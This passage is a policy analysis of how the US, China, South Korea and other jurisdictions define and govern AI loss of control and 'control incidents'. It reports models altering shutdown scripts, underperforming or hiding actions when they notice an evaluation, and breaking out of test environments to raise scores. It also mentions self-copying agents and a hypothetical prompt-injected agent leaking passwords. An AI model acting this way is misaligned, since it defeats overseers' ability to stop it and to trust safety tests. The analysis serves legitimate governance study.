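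- Neither the operator nor an attacker may have directed the action. The agencies therefore do not treat a hijacked or backdoored agent as the primary cause of a control incident.
- The policies and controls must serve to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. They can be implicit, so a company doesn't need to have forbidden every possible misdeed in writing.
- The action must be significant, but it need not affect anyone outside the company. It can happen in development, testing or ordinary use.

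The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Their examples of incidents outside computer security include agents making payments, contacting outsiders or moving machinery without permission.

This definition depends on what a system does unprompted. Biden's order was based on what a model's abilities would permit, so it could cover a model that had never misbehaved. The Key Practices instead define a control incident by whether an agent has crossed a limit its operator set, whatever the reason. The cause could be a hidden goal, training that rewarded reckless shortcuts, or a misreading of an ambiguous request. The agencies thus avoided the dispute over whether AI systems have intentions and made the term usable by engineers who have to act before they know the cause.

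Still, a control incident is a different thing from loss of control. The invented cases below fall on different sides of the relevant definitions:

| Case | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? | Loss of control, 2025 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaks passwords because a criminal hid instructions in a web page | Yes | No: an attacker directed it | No |
| An agent with the job of settling invoices pays one from an account outside its permissions | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
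| An agent breaks into another company's server unprompted, and engineers stop it the same day | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent copies itself unprompted to servers that nobody can find | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there is no clear way to stop it |
| A system resists shutdown on its operator's orders, and nobody can stop it | Probably | No: the operator directed it | Yes |
| Ministries come to depend on AI decisions that they can neither check nor do without | No | No | Yes, in the passive form |

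The category of control incidents is broader than loss of control because it includes events that engineers can end within minutes, but also narrower because it excludes the passive form and anything that a person ordered. The two overlap in the active, unintended form, including its early and minor stages. RAND's study of emergency planning, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines loss of control more severely, as a failure of oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, whereas a control incident needs no consequences outside the company.

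A low threshold is sensible for guidance on incidents. Engineers can't practise regaining control of an agent that is already beyond recovery, and studying minor failures and near-misses may show which controls are weak. However, a count of control incidents is a poor measure of how close anyone has come to losing control permanently, since the total could consist of a hundred stray payments or one agent that nearly escaped control.

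The definition also measures an agent against its operator's own rules, so a careless company with few rules could have fewer incidents to record than a strict one, although the reference to implicit policies limits this problem. The word "significant" leaves more room for judgement. The agencies advise organisations to set criteria and severity scores, and they list a common scoring system as an area for future work. Until one exists, two companies could classify the same event differently.

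The NSA helped write the guidance, but its own announcement describes control incidents differently. The NSA (2026) says that they involve significant actions with "real-world impacts" that lie "outside of the user's intent". The joint definition does not require real-world impact, and it excludes hijacked agents, which the NSA's wording covers because they also act outside their user's intent. The NSA's examples are forbidden network activity, stolen data and break-ins, all from computer security, although the joint text says that control incidents extend beyond it. This focus may be natural for an intelligence agency that defends networks, but a company that relied on the announcement alone would prepare for a different set of events from those in the joint guidance.

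The Key Practices can be read as a vindication of Lutnick's principle. The government had promised to concentrate on demonstrable risks, and when agents demonstrated one, the centre responded within about three months of OpenAI's first disclosure in July. But waiting for a demonstration can mean that agents break into other people's computers before the government acts. Earlier tests of how agents behave unprompted might have warned the companies. The mission page on NIST's website still lists the three risks from June 2025, so the response to control incidents rests on guidance that the agencies can withdraw or rewrite.

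### The bills to establish the centre in law

Congress has considered establishing the centre in law. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in a draft of 22 June, would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The draft does not mention loss of control. The director's first duty would be to improve security and reduce "any risk of misuse", such as jailbreaks, tampering and hidden instructions. The director would also arrange voluntary evaluations of risks to national or economic security, "including" cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

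That wording would let the centre study loss of control without obliging it to. The bill also supports work on reliability and interpretability, provides for yearly reports on new capabilities that matter for national security, and allows any other action the director considers necessary for the centre's activities. The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure in July, which may explain why it does not mention agents that act without instructions.

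The bill would change the centre's standing in government more than what it works on. It would guarantee the director a place in White House discussions between agencies on AI policy, from which the centre had reportedly been shut out, and direct access to the National Security Council. However, it would let the director decide whether to publish evaluations and keep companies' information confidential unless they agreed to release it. The centre could therefore remain as silent as it became in 2026. The bill would give the centre no power to regulate, and the section creating the centre would expire after five years.

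The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would establish the centre under the name Lutnick gave it. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. The bill lists 17 functions, from securing AI against cyberattacks to labelling synthetic images, and loss of control is not among them. The closest provision is in a separate testing programme, run with the Department of Energy, that would prioritise "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", among other dangers. This provision covers an agent's ability to carry out an attack but not whether it would start one unprompted.

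The Senate bill would also have the centre provide a toolkit for anticipating, responding to and recovering from "cybersecurity incidents" that involve AI. The toolkit would cover an agent that broke into a server, but it might not cover one that made an unauthorised payment, even though the Key Practices count that as a control incident.

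## The Chinese position: preventing loss of control while developing AI

In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee put loss of control last in a list of 26 AI risks. Two years later, in the third edition of the same guidance, it described models that had altered or disabled their shutdown scripts, and it classed this behaviour as a defect of existing technology. But the guidance is not binding, and the body that China presents abroad as its AI institute is a network of universities and laboratories.

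The committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

### The last of 26 risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased output or stolen models, and those that arise from its use. The last risk it lists is AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", where systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

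TC260's description covers only an extreme version of the active form of loss of control. The British institute already planned to test for self-replication. But there is no agreed test for self-awareness, and the British discussion paper of October 2023 had made its argument without it. TC260 made the danger sound more remote than necessary by adding self-awareness.

A table at the end of the framework pairs each risk with countermeasures. For loss of control, the technical measure is to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors with efficient emergency controls. These would help a hospital whose diagnostic system malfunctioned, but they would do little about a model that copied itself out of a developer's laboratory.

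TC260's advice to users in the same sectors is more useful because it addresses the passive form of loss of control, which the list of risks leaves out. TC260 advises organisations to keep AI products under human authorisation, avoid relying on them completely, and record when staff reject an AI decision. Organisations should also be able to return quickly to human methods after an accident. A housing office, for example, would need staff who still know how to rank applications by hand.

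The committee also wanted AI systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity to be listed on an official register. This resembles the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, but TC260 gave no number.

### From a future leap to present misbehaviour

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. They moved loss of control into a new category for AI's wider effects on society, alongside lost jobs and rising demand for electricity. The description of the risk hardly changed. As translated in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), the description says it "cannot be excluded" that AI will make a sudden leap in intelligence, develop self-awareness and end up "vying with humanity for control". Like the British Office for Science two years earlier, the drafters did not rule out the danger or give a probability.

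The subject did become more prominent elsewhere in the document. TC260 added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, to the four from 2024. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, under which people should keep the final decision at critical stages. The remedies also became more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, quotes a recommendation for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. A circuit breaker would stop a system automatically when it passed some limit, and one-click control would let an operator stop it immediately, but both work only if the system cannot tamper with them.

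TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September 2026, contains evidence that some systems can. Citing industry reports, the committee describes three kinds of behaviour:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, for instance by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were in an evaluation, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
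- Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

TC260 concluded that such behaviour makes it harder to operate models safely, interrupt them and trust safety test results. It classed the cases as inherent flaws of models, alongside hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact). The entry describes models that break rules to finish a task, and does not involve self-awareness. TC260 has a separate entry for attacks in which somebody feeds a model malicious instructions. It thus separated a model's unprompted behaviour from behaviour caused by an attacker, a month before the American agencies made a similar distinction in their Key Practices.

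The more distant danger of AI escaping human control still appears in the introduction to the list of risks. In the preface, TC260 adds that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it.

| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
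|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | Last of the ethical risks | A risk to society; also a principle | A flaw in models; a risk to society; also a principle |
| What might happen | AI becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Models deceive evaluators, take permissions and refuse instructions; AI escapes human control |
| Remedies or aims | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers; one-click control; final decisions by people | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

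The last cell of the table comes almost word for word from China's president, Xi Jinping. In July 2026 he called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and two months later TC260 listed the same four things in the same order. The principle therefore has the highest political backing, though Chinese officials would also repeat a leader's phrase if they had no further plans.

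### Words with a wider meaning

Counting how often "loss of control" appears in these texts would be misleading because the Chinese word, *shikong*, also applies to ordinary accidents. Version 1.0 uses it for failures of self-driving cars or medical systems after improper use or an attack. Version 2.0 uses it for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a form of misuse.

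*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, the term means either that something stops working according to rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to direct it. Neither meaning requires that control be difficult to regain. TC260 names agents whose behaviour gets out of control as a prominent risk in version 3.0. That phrase could therefore cover anything from a stray payment to a permanent escape, which makes it closer to the American "control incident" than to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*.

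The word *anquan* poses a similar problem because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, it can mean either safety or security. The argument over the British institute's change of name would therefore be hard to follow in Chinese, and a Chinese plan for AI *anquan* may be mostly about censorship or computer security.

### How guidance becomes a rule

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 of the framework to a toolbox that prepares for more detailed rules. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to voluntary guidance from NIST, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. By October, standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force.

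Labels help people recognise AI-generated text and images and help the authorities trace them. They do nothing to keep a system under control. The work that comes closer to loss of control has not got as far:

- **Risk grading.** Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project. The grade depends on where an organisation uses an AI system, how intelligent the system is and how widely it is in use. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard.
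- **Emergency response.** On 22 September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines for classifying AI incidents and responding to them. They do not explicitly address the risks of frontier AI, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, points out.
- **Agents.** TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents with 11 threats and matching countermeasures. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that it deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, but that its limits on autonomy and its mechanisms for human intervention suggest some concern about loss of control.

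The grading scheme could underrate the risk from unreleased models. It would probably give an agent running part of a power grid a higher grade than the same agent booking meeting rooms, which is sensible. But an unreleased model in a developer's laboratory has no public application and hardly any users, so two of the three factors would make it look minor, even though the incidents of summer 2026 began in test environments.

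Statutes have added little so far. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added AI to the text but, according to Concordia AI, created no new binding obligations for developers. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the national legislature included AI legislation in its plans for both 2025 and 2026 but had not published an official draft. Scholars have published their own drafts, including one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would create an AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities.

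Still, "not mandatory" means something different in China than in the United States. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that version 3.0 is not compulsory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. Ignoring the framework would not in itself break the law, but a Chinese company's own regulator guided the writing of it.

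### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's role in the AI institutes' early meetings and joint tests was uncertain. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the Paris AI Action Summit. The summit's list of side events labelled it China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

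The English name puts safety before development. The Chinese name reverses the order and calls the body a research network, which describes it better. Its founders include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It launched without an announced director. The website listed ten experts, many of them leaders of the member institutions, but did not give their roles. DigiChina also noted that two groups with similar aims, the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance and one in Shanghai, were not listed as members.

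A minister can tell the British institute to test models for deception, and its director can assign staff to the job. The Chinese association is a network whose members have their own management and research plans, and DigiChina found it unclear how the association would affect them. Because the members already employ many of China's leading AI researchers, the association could take part in discussions abroad without first recruiting technical staff. But outsiders can't easily tell who is responsible if a particular risk goes untested.

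The association has said little about loss of control in describing its task. The Institute for AI International Governance, a Tsinghua body, describes that task as evaluating the safety of frontier AI, working on safety standards, and holding exchanges with foreign institutes on China's behalf. All of this work could include loss of control, but the description doesn't mention it. The institute's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) gives the theme of the 11 February launch event as progress in AI technology and its application.

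People at the member institutions discuss loss of control more directly, but in their own names. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote a commentary on version 2.0 for the regulator's website, in which he said the framework's central aim was to keep technology under human control. The Tsinghua glossary is the work of a university centre. Neither is evidence that the association has a programme on loss of control.

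AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts China among the few jurisdictions with a dedicated AI safety institute, which it defines broadly as a government-backed institution with a focus on AI risks. The association meets that definition but has much less in common with the British institute than the label suggests. It may also lose its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that a new world AI organisation promoted by China would replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety. Version 3.0 is consistent with that prediction, because its principle on international cooperation mentions the World AI Cooperation Organization and not the association.

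### Brakes and accelerator

Ding Xuexiang, China's top science and technology official, explained the reasoning behind the Chinese position at Davos in January 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that he saw no contradiction between development and safety, and compared AI to driving on a highway, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He also called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a probable danger that people neglect.

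The comparison is reasonable because China wants AI throughout its economy and government, and the more it depends on AI systems, the more it would lose if they stopped following instructions. A factory owner has little reason to buy an agent that might not stop when told to. On this view, control is part of what makes AI useful, and a government can pay for it out of the same budget and for the same reasons as the rest of its AI policy. The American AI Action Plan used a similar argument to justify research on control for defence, and China extends it to the civilian economy.

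The Chinese position also avoids making policy depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Wen argues that the level of protection should follow the specific risks that emerge as the technology develops, so a company with a harmless product need not meet the same requirements as one with a dangerous agent. Version 3.0 provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision and correct mistakes. If control becomes harder, the requirements can increase even while people still disagree about the risk of extinction.

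The Communist Party has its own reason to take loss of control seriously, since, as Sheehan and Singer observe, AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. The government puts great effort into supervising what people say online, so it is likely to be concerned about software that ignores instructions.

Ding's comparison overlooks competition because it has only one driver. Developers compete with each other and with foreign rivals, and one that delays a model to study its behaviour may lose customers to another that doesn't. TC260's principles do not resolve this conflict. Version 3.0 makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and goal. Its principle on dangers to human survival calls for timely action but sets no point at which a developer should stop. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more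 weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

### Whether the wording directs any work

The texts have changed a great deal, but there is much less evidence that they have shifted money, staff or testing towards loss of control. Wang called version 2.0 a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered bringing existential risks into policy one of its most important changes. Both are well placed to know what the drafters meant, but they were explaining an official document to the public and had little reason to criticise it.

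The influence of scientists is better evidence of a real shift. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer at the World AI Conference in Shanghai about losing control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The same concern is in the preface to version 3.0. A person with access to the leadership was therefore making the argument a year before the committee did, though this doesn't prove that Zheng put it in the preface. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also found that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely while continuing to invest heavily in developing and deploying AI.

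Other state experts rank the danger lower. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AGI but gives it medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. The think tank wrote before version 3.0, and the incidents of 2026 may have changed its view. Its ranking was consistent with China's binding rules at the time. Sheehan and Singer find that control over politically sensitive content has driven those rules, and they expect this to continue. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but the leadership had not made up its mind.

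A serious commitment would be easiest to see in testing. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. A year later an official at the regulator's technical centre still saw gaps. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, he called for regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. All three tests are worthwhile, and the American finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak suggests that testing safeguards is urgent. But none would show whether a model lies to its evaluators or resists shutdown, the behaviour that TC260 had just described.

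Concordia AI, in Beijing, monitors frontier models independently of the association. According to the titles of the 2026 updates in its *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control stagnated, and by August its risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models past a key threshold. These results don't separate Chinese developers from foreign ones, so they cannot show that Chinese policy failed. But a year after TC260 recommended circuit breakers, Concordia AI was recording more danger from frontier models.

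## Mixed positions: South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and Europe

When South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024, the science ministry said the institute would lead the country's research on AI risks "such as abuse and loss of control" (The Korea Times, 2024). Canada described the same danger without using the term. Japan and Singapore organised their institutes around other subjects, and France put its institute under a national security body. The European Union went furthest in law by requiring companies to assess the risk themselves. Apart from some domestic models, the systems these bodies would most want to test come from the United States or China.

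### South Korea

The Asia Business Daily's coverage of the South Korean institute's opening, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, defines loss of control broadly, listing autonomous replication, AI weapon systems and superintelligence as examples. Testers can already measure replication in current models, but not superintelligence. An AI weapon that follows its commander's orders may be dangerous, but it is not out of control.

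The institute's own description, in Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment*, is more exact. It gives two examples of risks that need management at national level. One is models that help people develop or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other is models that could "circumvent human oversight" by bypassing safety mechanisms, by manipulation and deception, or by copying themselves without explicit human consent. Biden's executive order had also placed evasion of control beside weapons, but the Korean wording makes clear that the model does the evading. The institute attributes both examples to global discussions and does not describe a test for either.

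Korea AISI's *AI Safety Research* sets out plans for early work on the long-term risks of advanced models, including their alignment with human values and "strategies for coexistence". The same programme covers bias, explainability, cyber defence and deepfake detection. No team works only on loss of control. Korea AISI's *Organization* shows three research sections: one for policy and international cooperation, one for identifying and evaluating risks, and one for fundamental research.

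A separate control team like Britain's would have taken up a large share of the South Korean institute's staff. The institute opened with eight people on loan from its host, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and planned to grow to about 30, while its British counterpart had about 130. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said on opening day that it would run evaluations on deepfakes, because the government had already budgeted for countermeasures in 2025.

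South Korea then did what Britain has only promised to do, and gave its institute a basis in law. The AI Basic Act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect a year later, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's introduction describes the Act as establishing the institute, but the legal text is weaker. Kim quotes Article 12 in the slides for a talk, 김 (2025), *보다 안전한 AI 생태계와 디지털 시민의식*. Under it, the science minister "may" operate an institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and to maintain trust. The institute has six tasks:

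1. define and analyse risks to AI safety;
2. study AI safety policy;
3. study criteria and methods for evaluating safety;
4. study safety technology and standards;
5. cooperate with other countries;
6. support the safety of AI systems under Article 32.

The list does not mention loss of control or any other particular danger. The first task lets the institute work on loss of control for as long as its director and the ministry want it to, but a later minister could drop the subject without changing the law. The third task covers research into evaluation methods but does not expressly require the institute to evaluate anything.

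Article 32 of South Korea's AI law places safety duties on systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. For loss of control, this threshold has the same weakness as the one in Biden's order. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that computing power is a poor predictor of risk and that the law should stop using it as the criterion. It also recommends that Article 12 authorise the institute to work on systems after deployment.

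Economic growth is an official aim of both South Korea's law and its institute. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the country was the first to set formal safety requirements for high-performance AI, and that the ministry designed the law primarily to foster the domestic industry. On its "About us" page, Korea AISI promises to help Korean AI companies become competitive and enter the world market. On the institute's opening day, Kim called it a collaborative institution and "not a regulatory agency".

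In 2025 the institute began drawing up a national map of AI risks. The version in Kim's slides starts from four sources of harm: ordinary people, malicious people, AI used as a tool, and AI that acts autonomously. It follows each risk through design, development, deployment and use to the resulting kind of damage, and provides for naming the ministry responsible. The US-based Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has worked with the Koreans on the map since July 2025 and links the project to concern over "diminishing human control of autonomous systems". The map does not estimate how likely loss of control is, but it includes the risk in government planning, which is useful if an agent causes damage that no ministry considers its responsibility.

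Two years after the institute opened, the work Kim describes is mostly practical. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, an interview for ZDNet Korea, 김 (2026) says the institute has evaluated models from the government's programme to build Korean foundation models. The institute also took part in safety checks before Kakao, a Korean internet company, and the National Assembly deployed AI. One reason to test models in Korea is that a model can be safer in English than in Korean, or the reverse.

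Kim's account of AI agents comes closest to loss of control. He warned that agents can harm people who don't use AI, even when nobody intends it, because an agent may have wider permissions than its user expects and carry on without checking. He wants people to approve any step that is hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money. Because nobody can follow every step an agent takes, he also wants other AI systems to monitor agents, and he wants logs that let investigators find out why an agent acted as it did. The American agencies had warned a month earlier against relying on AI monitors alone, and Kim's logs and human approvals would provide some of the backup they had in mind.

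He has also asked the government for a shielded test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. If an agent misbehaved during a test there, the damage should not spread to other systems. The facility would help prevent escapes like the one in the summer of 2026, whatever the agent's motive.

The institute's main difficulty is getting access to models before their release. Kim said that companies do not grant access just because the institute wants to run an evaluation, and that South Korea would have to secure it through diplomacy and legislation. Digital Today reports that the institute has a cooperation agreement with OpenAI, which had already signed similar ones with the American, British and Japanese institutes. Such an agreement makes access easier to request, but Kim still listed access as a problem to solve two years after the institute opened. Despite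 its basis in law, the Korean institute appears to have less access to leading models than Britain's.

### Canada

The Canadian institute refers to systems that may "hinder human oversight". This describes the first stage of active loss of control, when a system makes itself harder to supervise, but not what happens if people can't regain control. It is therefore closer to what a test can detect than the Korean examples of weapons and superintelligence.

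The Canadian government promised C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute and divided the research into two streams. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds projects that scientists propose, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. This arrangement suits a country with many prominent AI researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and few frontier developers. It also allows work on loss of control to go ahead without an order from a minister, if a scientist proposes it and reviewers approve it.

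The Canadian institute has also contributed to Britain's fund for alignment research, and the two governments renewed their partnership in October 2026. Canada's support for work on loss of control is clearer from its spending than from the wording of its mandate.

### Japan

Japan founded its institute in February 2024, before any of the others in this section. Its first director, Akiko Murakami, presented it at a technology trade fair that October. The title of her slides, 村上 (2024), *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてと AI Safety Instituteのご紹介*, describes AI safety as supporting Japan's AI strategy. Murakami had previously done research at IBM's Tokyo laboratory, and while director she was also chief data officer of Sompo Japan, an insurance company. A large insurer uses AI systems built by others, so its first concern is whether they work reliably and handle customers' data properly.

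The institute's guide for evaluators, first published in September 2024, has the same emphasis. It lists ten aspects of a system to evaluate:

- harmful output;
- false information and manipulation;
- fairness and inclusion;
- high-risk or unintended uses;
- privacy;
- security;
- explainability;
- robustness;
- data quality;
- whether others can verify the system.

Human control is not among the guide's ten headings. The heading on manipulation is relevant because a system that can steer people's decisions could also persuade a supervisor not to intervene. Robustness is relevant too, since a robust system should keep following instructions in unfamiliar conditions. But someone could cover all ten headings without asking whether a model would resist being shut down or hide its actions from its operator. The guide mostly deals with reliability, misuse and users' rights.

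This was a sensible choice for the guide's readers, many of whom put other companies' models into their own products. A bank that buys a customer-service system can check whether it leaks account details, but it lacks the staff and access to find out whether the underlying model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, which is a job for the developer or a state institute.

### Singapore and the Singapore Consensus

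Singapore's institute is part of a university centre for digital trust. Its four areas of work are testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, assurance about the origin of content, and governance. Loss of control could come under testing or safe design, but none of the four areas requires work on it.

Singapore's main contribution to the subject is a conference for scientists. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for technical safety research. Participants included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and several governments. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which came out of the conference, has a section on how to assess the risk of loss of control. A second conference, in May 2026, had participants from 13 countries and led to a new edition in July.

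| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Systems concerned | Advanced AI "such as AGI" | Advanced AI in general |
| Routes to loss of control | Passive handover; active undermining | The same, with more on gradual change across society and on people who deliberately release autonomous systems |
| Evidence | Some systems use limited abilities to undermine control, for instance to avoid replacement | The same, with experiments on replication, resistance to shutdown and self-improvement |
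| Are current systems capable enough? | No | No |
| Disagreement among experts | Described at length | Omitted from the section |
| Research wanted | Estimates of how likely each control method is to work | Tests that still work when models recognise them; clear red lines; checks on AI systems that supervise other AI |

Loss of control became a more practical subject in the year between the two editions. The 2026 text describes behaviour that undermines control as already a major obstacle to safety testing. The scientists also point to existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and report fears that such systems could soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. They suggest telling outside authorities when a company's internal use of AI passes a regulatory threshold. A companion report on agents lists human oversight and the ability to interrupt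 agents among its ten principles.

The absence of the paragraph on disagreement is harder to interpret. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues wrote that experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of loss of control. The 2026 edition does not suggest that experts have since come to agree. It describes assessment of the risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", and finds that the new experiments show particular abilities but not that any system could escape control completely.

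Both editions are limited to technical research and give institutes no instructions. Contributors to the 2025 edition took part as individuals, but they included staff of the Singaporean, Japanese, Korean, British and French institutes and of the EU AI Office. People from institutes whose official texts contain little or nothing about loss of control thus helped make it an international research priority. Kim, the director of the Korean institute, contributed to the 2026 edition.

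### France and the European Union

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in January 2025. INESIA coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory, LNE. Its tasks are to analyse systemic risks to national security, evaluate the performance and reliability of models, and support AI regulation, though it does not regulate AI itself.

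Those tasks don't explicitly include loss of control, although it would fit under the first and perhaps the last. INESIA's parent body, which coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister, could take an interest in systems that escape human control, as MI5 did in Britain. But INESIA's members have their own staff and priorities, which may leave responsibility as unclear as it is in the Chinese association.

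The EU AI Office is a regulator. Loss of control is one of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). Developers therefore have to assess and reduce the risk, and the Office has to judge whether they have done so adequately.

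That spares the Office from inventing and running every test, but it still needs a standard for judging the results. Uuk and colleagues, who call the existing evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", advise regulators against holding every risk to the same standard of proof, because a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might be irresponsible. For example, a regulator could reasonably ask a company for a trial showing that a filter blocks dangerous chemistry questions, but not for one that releases a model onto the internet to see whether anyone can regain control of it.

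They also warn against taking resources away from risks with better evidence. For a small institute, this warning is weaker than it seems because, as they point out, tests of persuasion and replication are also useful for studying misuse.

### The international network and its joint tests

The institutes' formal cooperation began at the Seoul summit. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of working together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members and the United States as chair.

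In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the British and American bodies had dropped "Safety" from their names, so the old title no longer fitted two of the largest members. The members can also work together on measurement while disagreeing about which dangers matter. For example, Japan can compare methods for testing data leaks with Britain without accepting Britain's view of loss of control. However, the new name does not specify what the members should measure, and in practice they have chosen subjects on which they could easily agree.

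After the 2024 pilot on general benchmarks, the network turned to testing agents in July 2025. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The tests showed that agents can have trouble handling sensitive data properly even when nobody is attacking them.

Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed this up with a joint evaluation of whether agents leak data during ordinary use. An agent might, for instance, prepare a correct briefing for a supplier but attach a file of staff salaries. This could happen because the agent misunderstands who the audience is, does not know privacy norms, or hallucinates. According to the Singapore institute's web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the testers gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as office work and customer service, and found that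 an agent can complete its task and still mishandle data. Scoring agents only on correct answers would therefore miss such failures.

This is closer to loss of control than a hijacking test, because it examines what an agent does without an attacker. If the agent sent the salary file against its operator's policy, and the breach was significant, the American agencies could class the event as a control incident. But sending the file would not make the agent harder to stop. None of these exercises tested whether a model would resist shutdown, copy itself or deceive its overseers to avoid control.

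### Why the positions differ

| Body | Own basis in law | Power over developers | Loss of control in its texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | None | Named at the launch; described on its website; absent from the Act's list of tasks |
| Canada | None | None | Described as hindering human oversight |
| Japan | None | None | Absent from the guide's ten headings |
| Singapore | None | None | Absent from the four areas of work |
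| France | None | None | Not named; could fall under systemic risks |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Supervision and fines | Named in the Code of Practice |

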